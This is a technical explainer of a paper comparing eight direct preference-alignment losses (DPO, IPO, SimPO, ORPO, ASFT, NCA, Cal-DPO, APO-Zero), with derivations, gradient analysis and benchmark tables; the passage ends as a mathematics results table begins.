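# "The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur": a controlled comparison of preference-training losses

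## What direct alignment algorithms are and what the paper compares

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. They use a single loss (the quantity that training reduces), whereas the older approach first trains a separate model to grade answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023. Many variants have followed, often with reported gains over DPO.

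In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained models with eight of the algorithms under one protocol to test which design choice in these losses affects the quality of the trained model. They found that quality depends most on whether a loss compares the two answers in a pair with each other or scores each one separately, and much less on the formula for the score.

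The five authors, all at the company T-Tech, posted the paper on 3 February 2025 and revised it on 19 May 2025. They also presented an early version at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and a further revision, dated May 2026, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. Some numbers differ between versions. In the May 2025 abstract, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) report that tuning one parameter of the method ORPO gains 13.45 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The ICML version gives 3.46, as does the abstract they submitted to ICLR. The ICML version also adds tests on mathematical reasoning and is the current statement of their claims.

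### From human feedback to a single loss

A language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example answers by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer ($y_w$) and a rejected answer ($y_l$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A language model can also supply the judgements, as in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind most of the instruction-following experiments in the comparison.

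Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives each answer a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point:

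$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it involves several models and requires fresh samples throughout training.

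DPO aims at the same optimum without the reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues takes four steps.

1. For any given reward, the penalised objective has a known best solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute.
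2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
3. The Bradley–Terry model contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels.
4. The model under training now takes the place of $\pi^*$. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. Maximising the probability of the recorded preferences then means minimising, for each pair,

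$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

Each update on this loss raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with the same weight on both. The weight is close to 1 when the model ranks the rejected answer far above the chosen one, one half when it ranks them equally, and close to 0 when it ranks the chosen answer far above the rejected one. Since β multiplies the log-ratios inside the weight, it sets how soon a pair stops producing large updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

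Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, coined the name "direct alignment algorithms" for losses of this kind, though he admits in *Lecture 6* that it "didn't stick much". He also thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and says that in current practice DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used DPO in 2025.

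### Two scores, and the length of an answer

Every one of the eight losses computes a number for each answer from the model's probability of it. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this number the scalar score, and sort the methods into two families by it:

$$r^{\text{ref}}(y,x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad r^{\text{odds}}(y,x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

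The reference-ratio score follows directly from the DPO derivation. If training starts from the reference model, the score is initially zero for every answer, and it then measures how much more or less probable the answer has become. The odds-ratio score is the log odds of the answer and needs no reference model. It has no comparable derivation from the RLHF objective, but Gorbatovski and colleagues include it because methods built on it had worked in practice.

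Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced the use of odds in *ORPO*, which runs SFT and preference training at the same time. They argued that in this setting a plain probability ratio suppresses the rejected answers too strongly, because the model has not yet adapted to the domain. The odds ratio discriminates more mildly. Because this argument concerns simultaneous training, it gives no particular reason to prefer the odds once SFT is complete.

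Length complicates both scores. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities (tokens are words or pieces of words), so long answers have very low probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$. Its odds are practically identical to its probability, because the denominator of the odds, one minus the probability, is almost exactly 1. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives this answer a normalised probability of 0.5 and log odds of zero. ORPO and ASFT both normalise this way before computing the odds.

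SimPO also normalises by length, but for a different reason. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) dropped the reference model and used the average log-probability per token as the score, because this is close to the quantity that guides text generation. The paper found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. When the score was a summed log-probability instead, the model tended to produce longer and worse answers. The paper's comparison on Mistral 7B is fairly typical of the claims that the later paper set out to check. SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 (a rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers), against 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO and 11.8% for IPO.

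Gorbatovski and colleagues used length normalisation only in the methods that originally had it. Both odds-ratio methods therefore normalise, whereas DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero do not. A difference between ORPO and DPO could come from the score or from the normalisation.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

The paper's main claim rests on the other axis, whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference $s_w-s_l$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss is a sum of separate terms, one that pushes $s_w$ up and one that pushes $s_l$ down. The names come from research on ranking in search engines and similar systems, where pairwise losses have often been more robust.

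For example, suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 0.5 and −0.5 in one pair, and 5.5 and 4.5 in another. The DPO loss, which is pairwise, is 0.31 for both pairs with β = 1, because the gap is 1 in both. The preference part of ASFT, a pointwise loss, is 0.95 for the first pair and 4.52 for the second, nearly all of it due to the rejected answer's high score. Because pairwise losses depend only on the gap, they can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. Lambert describes this side effect for DPO.

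The table gives all eight losses in their original form for a single pair. The symbol $p_w$ is the length-normalised probability of the chosen answer.

| Loss type | Score | Method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Reference-ratio | DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)$ |
| Pairwise | Reference-ratio | IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | $\left(s_w-s_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ |
| Pairwise | Average log-probability, treated as reference-ratio | SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l-\gamma)$ |
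| Pairwise | Odds-ratio | ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | $-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ |
| Pointwise | Reference-ratio | APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization Zero) | $-\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l)$ |
| Pointwise | Reference-ratio | NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta s_w)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$ |
| Pointwise | Reference-ratio | Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) | $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)+\left(s_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(s_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ |
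| Pointwise | Odds-ratio | ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) | $-\log p_w-\lambda\left[\log\sigma(s_w)+\log\sigma(-s_l)\right]$ |

ORPO and ASFT are one-stage methods, which combine the SFT loss and the preference loss using a weight λ, and they have no β. The other six are two-stage methods and start from a model that has finished SFT. To compare all eight on equal terms, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT part of ORPO and ASFT into a separate stage and gave both methods a β.

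Unlike DPO, IPO sets a target, $1/(2\beta)$, for the gap between the two answers' scores. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observed that if the data always favour one answer over another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit them only with an infinite gap in reward. DPO then drives the probability of the losing answer to zero, however large β is, whereas IPO stops widening the gap at its target. (They also criticise DPO for relying on "pointwise rewards", meaning that it assumes a single number for the worth of each answer. DPO's loss is still pairwise.) SimPO's γ is also a margin, but a softer one. The chosen answer has to lead by γ before the pair's pull on the model drops below half its maximum.

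SimPO has no reference model, but Gorbatovski and colleagues group it with the reference-ratio methods in the table by assuming a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability. This assumption doesn't change the loss, because it adds the same constant to the average log-probability of every answer, and the constant cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other.

Cal-DPO is harder to classify because its first term is the DPO comparison with β set to 1. The paper's appendix lists it as a pointwise method, but the formal definition there allows only separate terms for the two answers, so Cal-DPO is not purely pointwise. The label still fits in practice, because the squared terms have much larger gradients than the pairwise term. The best β for Cal-DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.0003, which puts the targets in the squared terms at about +1,667 and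 −1,667. At the start of training, the gradient of those terms with respect to each score is more than 3,000 in magnitude, while the pairwise term's gradient can never exceed 1.

NCA does not fit the simple description of a pointwise loss either. Two of its three terms act on the chosen answer's score in opposite directions and balance at $\beta s_w=\log 2$, or about 0.69. Above that value, the loss pushes the score back down. NCA still counts as pointwise because it treats the two answers separately.

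Three of the four methods of each type use the reference-ratio score or count as using it. The fourth, ORPO in one group and ASFT in the other, uses the odds-ratio score. Among these eight methods, the only evidence about the score is therefore how ORPO and ASFT perform compared with the other methods in their groups.

### Earlier attempts at a common framework

Other researchers had already tried to organise these losses. DPO and IPO apply different functions, logistic and quadratic respectively, to the same difference of scores, and *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), by Tang and colleagues, treats such losses as members of a convex family. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, and *RainbowPO* (2024), by Zhao, Winata and colleagues, break DPO variants down into components such as margins and reshaped rewards. *RainbowPO* describes ORPO, for instance,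 as a method without a reference model that combines an SFT term, a form of length regularisation and odds in place of a likelihood ratio. *Declarative characterizations of direct preference alignment algorithms* derives a symbolic logical expression for each loss and uses these expressions to relate known losses and find new ones.

According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this literature has mostly varied the score or the shape of the loss within the pairwise family, without testing the pairwise comparison itself. They acknowledge related work by Calandriello and colleagues (2024), who studied contrastive and non-contrastive losses in online training, where the model generates new answers as it learns. For training on a fixed dataset, the closest earlier experiment is a comparison by Saeidi and colleagues (2025). It covered fewer methods at one model size and held β fixed. It also left out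 ORPO and ASFT, so it included no method that uses the odds-ratio score.

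## Separating fine-tuning from preference training and adding β to ORPO and ASFT

Unlike DPO, the original ORPO and ASFT use an odds-ratio score, train in one stage and lack β, so a direct comparison with DPO could not isolate the effect of the score. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore first worked out how the ORPO and ASFT losses relate to each other and whether the SFT part can be separated.

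### How the two preference losses are related

Let $a$ be the length-normalised probability of the chosen answer and $b$ that of the rejected one. The function σ undoes the log odds, so $\sigma\big(\log\frac{a}{1-a}\big)=a$ and $\sigma\big(-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\big)=1-b$. The preference part of ASFT then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log a-\log(1-b)$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes/no classifier, with the chosen answer as the "yes" example and the rejected answer as the "no" example. The second term is an extension of the "unlikelihood" term that Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make unwanted tokens less probable, applied to whole answers instead of individual tokens.

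ORPO applies σ to the difference between the two log odds:

$$\sigma\Big(\log\tfrac{a}{1-a}-\log\tfrac{b}{1-b}\Big)=\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives the ASFT expression plus one more term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log a-\log(1-b)+\log\big[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big]$$

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability $a$ and a second, independent coin lands heads with probability $b$. The ASFT loss is the negative log-probability that the first lands heads and the second tails. The ORPO loss is the negative log-probability of the same result given that exactly one coin lands heads. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, the ASFT loss is 1.204. The bracket in the extra term equals 0.5, which reduces the ORPO loss to 0.511.

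The bracket is the probability that exactly one coin lands heads, so it cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm is never positive. The ASFT loss is therefore an upper bound on the ORPO loss for all values of $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues state the bound with an unnecessary extra condition, $a+b\le 1$. The bound still holds in the example above, where $a+b>1$. This matters somewhat in practice because length-normalised probabilities are not shares of a single total, so two of them can easily add up to more than 1.

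Gorbatovski and colleagues also infer from the bound that minimising the ASFT loss minimises the ORPO loss. This does not follow, because the gap between the two losses changes with $a$ and $b$. For example, when the probabilities fall from $a=0.9$, $b=0.8$ to $a=0.6$, $b=0.5$, the ASFT loss falls from 1.715 to 1.204 but the ORPO loss rises from 0.368 to 0.511. The inference is safe only if the ASFT loss reaches zero, which would require $a=1$ and $b=0$. The ORPO loss would then also be zero, since it is never negative and cannot exceed the ASFT loss.

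The original ASFT loss adds the SFT term $-\log a$ to λ times the preference term, giving $-(1+\lambda)\log a-\lambda\log(1-b)$. The preference term already contains $-\log a$, so the SFT term only increases its weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore hypothesised that one could finish SFT first and then train on the preference term alone, for ORPO as well as ASFT.

The argument is weaker for ORPO, because its extra term can cancel the pressure to raise the chosen answer's probability. If $a$ falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and $b$ from 0.5 to 0.3, the ORPO preference loss drops from 0.511 to 0.357 even though the chosen answer has become less probable. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether ORPO can do without the SFT term.

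### One stage against two

The test used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Both stages used UltraFeedback, and its chosen answers served as the SFT examples, so the two-stage runs had no extra data. The two-stage runs had one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT and one of preference training. The one-stage runs lasted one or two epochs, which kept the amount of training similar. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried three learning rates for each set-up and, for one-stage training, four values of λ between 0.1 and 1, of which the largest, λ = 1, worked best.

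The table gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on ArenaHard, another benchmark scored by a judge model, both in per cent.

| Method | Training | AlpacaEval 2 LC | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO | One stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO | SFT, then preference loss alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ORPO | SFT, then SFT and preference losses together | 13.4 | 7.7 |
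| ASFT | One stage | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT | SFT, then preference loss alone | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| ASFT | SFT, then SFT and preference losses together | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| DPO | SFT, then preference loss alone | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding a separate SFT stage raises ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.3 points, level with DPO's, though DPO stays 2.2 points ahead on ArenaHard. ASFT gains only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is barely distinguishable from noise because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7. ASFT's gain on ArenaHard, from 7.5 to 10.6, is clearer because the confidence intervals do not overlap.

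Adding a separate SFT stage does not by itself produce the improvement. When the SFT term stayed in the loss after that stage, both methods scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than in one-stage training. The paper does not test an explanation for this. One possibility is that the SFT term keeps pulling the model towards the chosen answers at full strength, however well the model already ranks the pair. The learning rate may also have contributed. The best rate for ORPO with the SFT term kept was $10^{-6}$, the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried in that set-up, so a higher rate might have done better.

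Learning rates also complicate the main comparison. One-stage ORPO did best at $10^{-5}$, whereas the separate preference stage did best at $5\times10^{-7}$, twenty times lower. One-stage training has to use a single rate for both the SFT loss and the preference loss. Part of the benefit of two stages may therefore come from setting the rates separately, and the experiment does not distinguish this from the benefit of doing SFT first.

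Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute ASFT's lower score to its loss being an upper bound on the ORPO loss, arguing that optimising the bound is less effective than optimising the ORPO loss itself. But the bound gives no reason to think the ORPO loss is the better target, and the evidence that ORPO produces better models comes from experiments.

### What β changes

With the SFT term gone, the remaining difference from the other methods is β. Gorbatovski and colleagues insert it as a factor on the odds-ratio score, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are again the scores of the chosen and rejected answers:

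$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)$$

Setting β = 1 recovers the original preference terms. Unlike λ, β is inside σ, so it changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. λ multiplies the whole preference term and so sets its weight relative to the SFT term. Without an SFT term, λ would only rescale the entire loss, and Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, largely cancels such a constant because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

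The gradients show this. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$. For the chosen answer in ASFT, $z=\beta s_w$, and the chain rule gives $-\beta(1-\sigma(\beta s_w))\nabla s_w$. For the rejected answer, $z=-\beta s_l$, and since $1-\sigma(-u)=\sigma(u)$, the result is $+\beta\sigma(\beta s_l)\nabla s_l$. Together:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\beta\big[(1-\sigma(\beta s_w))\,\nabla s_w-\sigma(\beta s_l)\,\nabla s_l\big]$$

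For ORPO, $z=\beta s_w-\beta s_l$, so both answers share one weight:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\beta\big(1-\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)\big)\,(\nabla s_w-\nabla s_l)$$

In both formulas $\nabla s=\nabla\log p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's length-normalised probability. The 2025 and 2026 texts both have a plus sign before the rejected answer's term in the ASFT gradient, which would make training raise the score of rejected answers. This looks like a misprint, since a proof in the first version of Gorbatovski and colleagues' paper uses the correct sign.

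With β = 1, ORPO gives a weight of 0.50 to a pair whose two scores are equal and 0.12 to a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model has not yet ranked correctly. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.50 and 0.45, so training pushes almost equally on every pair. ASFT works the same way but weights each answer separately, so with β = 1, a chosen answer with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.12 whatever the score of the rejected answer.

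β does not limit movement away from the reference model here as it does in DPO. DPO's scores start at zero, so with a high β a small change is enough to shrink the weights, and the model stays close to where it began. Odds-ratio scores are not zero at the start, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly gets nearly full weight under a high β until the order changes. This fits the observation by Gorbatovski and colleagues that the odds-ratio methods do not start near zero KL divergence at high β.

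### What tuning β gained

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the effect of β in two-stage training. They compared each method at β = 1 and its best learning rate with the same method after also tuning β. For Llama 3.1 8B, they now used UltraChat, about 208,000 instructional conversations, for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training. Tuning β added 3.46 points to ORPO's LC win rate and 8.27 points to ASFT's. They also trained the smaller Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and tuning β raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

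ASFT did badly at β = 1. Its LC win rate is 20.82 with β tuned, and subtracting the gain from tuning gives 12.55 at β = 1, compared with 10.27 for the SFT model alone. On summarisation, the same subtraction gives 43.8, compared with 35.6 for SFT alone and 87.2 after tuning. The original loss therefore added little to SFT, and comparing methods without adjusting β would have underrated ASFT.

ORPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is less certain. Its best configuration scored 28.25, but its three best averaged 25.67, so the other two averaged about 24.4, no better than the 24.79 implied for β = 1. The gain therefore depends largely on one configuration. ASFT's three best configurations averaged 20.26, far above its starting point.

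The best β also varied a good deal. For ORPO it was 0.5 on both Llama tasks described here, but 0.001 and 0.005 in later experiments on mathematics with two Qwen2.5 models. For ASFT it ranged from 0.001 on summarisation to 0.5 on mathematics with the larger Qwen2.5 model. The original value of 1 was not the best for either method in any of the six set-ups.

The May 2025 abstract gives a much larger gain for ORPO, 13.45 points, which is the tuned two-stage result (28.25) minus the one-stage result (14.8). Those runs differ in the value of β, but also in whether SFT was a separate stage and in the SFT data, which was UltraChat in one case and UltraFeedback in the other. Gorbatovski and colleagues nevertheless attribute the whole gain to introducing and tuning β, and they list it beside ASFT's 8.27, which does measure the effect of β alone. Subtracting ASFT's one-stage result from its tuned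 two-stage result would give about 6.3.

### Gradient directions when β is small

The first version of the paper also offered a theoretical reason to expect similar results from methods with the same score. Gorbatovski and colleagues proved three theorems about the direction of the gradient, which is what remains after dividing out its length:

- As β approaches 0, the ASFT gradient points in the same direction as the ORPO gradient.
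- The ORPO gradient has the same direction for every positive β.
- As β approaches 0, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero point in the same direction as that of DPO.

The first two follow from the formulas above. When β is tiny, both weights in the ASFT gradient approach one half, which leaves $-\frac{\beta}{2}(\nabla s_w-\nabla s_l)$. The ORPO gradient is always a multiple of the same difference. The reference-ratio methods behave similarly. For IPO, the target $1/(2\beta)$ becomes much larger than the current gap between the scores, so the gradient is roughly $-\frac{1}{\beta}(\nabla s_w-\nabla s_l)$. For NCA, the two opposing terms on the chosen answer partly cancel, leaving $-\frac{\beta}{4}(\nabla s_w-\nabla s_l)$.

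Gorbatovski and colleagues inferred that the methods within each family should perform similarly when β is small. But the theorems apply to a single pair, and training sums the gradients of many. At β = 1, ORPO gives less weight to pairs it already ranks well, while ASFT with a tiny β weights all pairs equally, so their summed gradients can point in different directions. The second theorem fails for a batch for the same reason. If it held, changing β would only change the size of ORPO's steps, which Adam mostly evens out, and the 7-point gain on summarisation would be hard to explain. The gradient directions do agree for whole batches if β becomes small in every method compared.

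The third theorem also requires all the methods to treat length alike. The reference model is fixed, so the reference-ratio score has the same gradient as the log-probability. SimPO normalises by length, so if the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300, it gives the chosen answer's total log-probability three times the weight of the rejected answer's, while DPO weights them equally. The two methods' gradients are then not parallel, however small β is. The first version of the paper avoids this problem by stating that it normalises wherever probabilities appear. The 2026 version, which omits the proofs, normalises only the methods that originally did so, and under that convention the theorem does not hold for SimPO.

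The odds-ratio and reference-ratio losses form two distinct families only because of normalisation. The odds-ratio gradient differs from the reference-ratio gradient by the factor $1/(1-p)$, which is 2.5 for a normalised probability of 0.6. Without normalisation, $p$ would be close to 0 for any answer of ordinary length, so the factor would be almost exactly 1 and the two families would be nearly identical.

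The first theorem suggests why ASFT gained so much from a smaller β. At β = 0.001, the best value for ASFT on summarisation, the weights are almost exactly one half for any plausible score, so ASFT's gradient is nearly that of a pairwise loss. The drawback is that the gradient hardly shrinks on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that too small a β can make DPO training unstable.

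### How much SFT data is enough

A separate SFT stage adds training, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested how much data it needs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations). They then applied all eight algorithms to each of the seven fine-tuned models and to the base model, and measured LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

Every method scored lower when it started from the base model than when it started after full SFT. But a small share of the SFT data closed most of the gap. In the first version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that increasing the SFT data from 3% to 5% of the full set more than doubled the final score. At around 10%, or 20,786 conversations, all the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. The SFT stage is then about a third of the size of the preference stage, which uses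 61,135 pairs. In a summary for general readers, they say "about 5–10%" is enough, but the 95% figure supports only the upper end of that range.

Every run used the settings that worked best after SFT on all of UltraChat. This probably put the smaller subsets at a disadvantage, which makes the result at 10% more convincing and the low scores below 5% less convincing. The test covers one model, one SFT dataset and one benchmark, so the percentage may not carry over to other data.

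With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that both use a reference model, but this cannot be the whole explanation. At 3%, ASFT, which has no reference model, beat APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, which all use one. It also beat ORPO and SimPO.

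## The comparison of eight methods and its results

After splitting ORPO and ASFT into two stages and giving them a β, Gorbatovski and colleagues could train all eight methods with the same procedure. Each run took a model that had finished SFT on UltraChat and trained it for one epoch on the preference pairs of UltraFeedback. The optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule were the same throughout, so for any one model only the loss and its settings changed.

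### The search for each method's best settings

Using the same β for every method would have been unfair, because on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the best value was 0.0003 for NCA and 1.0 for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore tried at least six values of β for each method, generally with four learning rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and compared the methods at their best settings. They did this for Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, measuring the results on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard. They also ran the search on the Reddit summarisation task, testing on 500 posts. The paper's experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

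The search was somewhat uneven. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO had only one learning rate, and DPO and IPO skipped the lowest rate because their scores were already falling as the rate dropped. By the listed values, the four pairwise methods had 67 configurations in total and the four pointwise methods had 112. Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours methods with more configurations, so this helped the pointwise methods.

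Some of the best settings also lie at the edge of the range tested. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate, so a lower one might have improved their results. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might have improved with a higher one.

### Chat and summarisation

The table gives win rates in per cent for the two Llama models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled (LC) and have standard deviations of about 0.5 points at 3B and 0.8 at 8B.

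| Method | Loss type | 8B AlpacaEval 2 LC | 8B ArenaHard | 3B AlpacaEval 2 LC | 3B ArenaHard | 3B summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.27 | 2.6 | 5.02 | 1.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 19.0 | 11.43 | 6.8 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 19.1 | 11.24 | 6.8 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 21.5 | 10.56 | 6.4 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 20.9 | 10.67 | 6.6 | 90.2 |
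| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 17.3 | 10.36 | 6.0 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 15.1 | 10.33 | 5.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 15.2 | 10.62 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 13.5 | 10.63 | 5.1 | 87.2 |

At 8B, the weakest pairwise method on AlpacaEval 2 (DPO) scores 3.6 points higher than the strongest pointwise method (NCA). The pairwise methods average 27.7 and the pointwise methods 22.6. Every pairwise method also scores higher than every pointwise method on ArenaHard, although the confidence intervals of DPO and APO-Zero overlap there. The two methods that use the odds-ratio score rank first and last on AlpacaEval 2, so the odds-ratio score alone gives no consistent advantage.

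The 3B results are much closer. All eight LC win rates lie within 1.1 points of each other, about twice the standard deviation of a single score. The pairwise methods lead on ArenaHard, though, by an average of 1.4 points. On summarisation, APO-Zero, a pointwise method, has the best result, and only ASFT is clearly worse. With 500 posts, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the other seven means little.

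The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covered only the Llama models. Gorbatovski and colleagues added Mistral 7B after publishing their claim about pairwise losses, which makes it a fairer test of that claim. On Mistral, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on ArenaHard and on both the LC and raw win rates of AlpacaEval 2. Some of the margins were small. On LC win rate, the pairwise method SimPO scored 23.05 and the pointwise method Cal-DPO scored 22.48. On ArenaHard, SimPO (22.3) led IPO (15.9), another pairwise method, by twice as much as IPO led Cal-DPO (12.7).

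### How firm the separation is

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pattern on the Llama models with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. For each division, the test computes the difference between the group averages, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the one between pairwise and pointwise methods. The division into pairwise and pointwise methods is itself one of the 70, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, which occurs only when the four pairwise methods rank in the top four.

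At 8B, p was 0.014 on all four measures: AlpacaEval 2's LC and raw win rates, ArenaHard, and MT-Bench. MT-Bench is another chat benchmark, judged here by Kimi K2.5. At 3B, p was 0.014 for the raw win rate and ArenaHard, 0.057 for the LC win rate, and 0.443 for MT-Bench. The 3B models therefore show some differences, but these are small and depend on the measure.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. All four measures score the same eight models, so they are not four independent confirmations. The eight methods are not independent either, since DPO, SimPO and ORPO apply the same logistic function to a difference of scores. Mistral's results agree with Llama 8B's, which is better evidence than the p-values because it involves new training runs on a different model.

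To check whether a method had won through one lucky configuration, Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best LC results. At 8B, the pairwise averages ran from 25.67 (ORPO) to 27.07 (IPO) and the pointwise averages from 20.26 (ASFT) to 22.75 (Cal-DPO), so every pairwise method still scored higher than every pointwise one. The order within the pairwise group changed, with ORPO dropping from first place to last. At 3B, NCA and Cal-DPO overtook SimPO and ORPO.

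A method could also score higher just because it moved further from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore plotted LC win rate against KL divergence from the SFT model. On Llama 8B, the pairwise methods offered the best trade-offs between the two, so moving further does not account for their lead.

### Mathematics without a judge model

The mathematics experiments used problems whose answers a program can check. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the mathematics part of UltraInteract, using 78,080 examples for SFT and 52,864 preference pairs. They tested the models on six sets of problems, ranging from school-level GSM8K to the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions. Each model made 8 attempts at every problem, or 32 for AIME, and its score was the share of correct attempts, averaged over four random seeds.

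| Method | Loss type | 7B average | 14B average | 14B GSM8K | 14B MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
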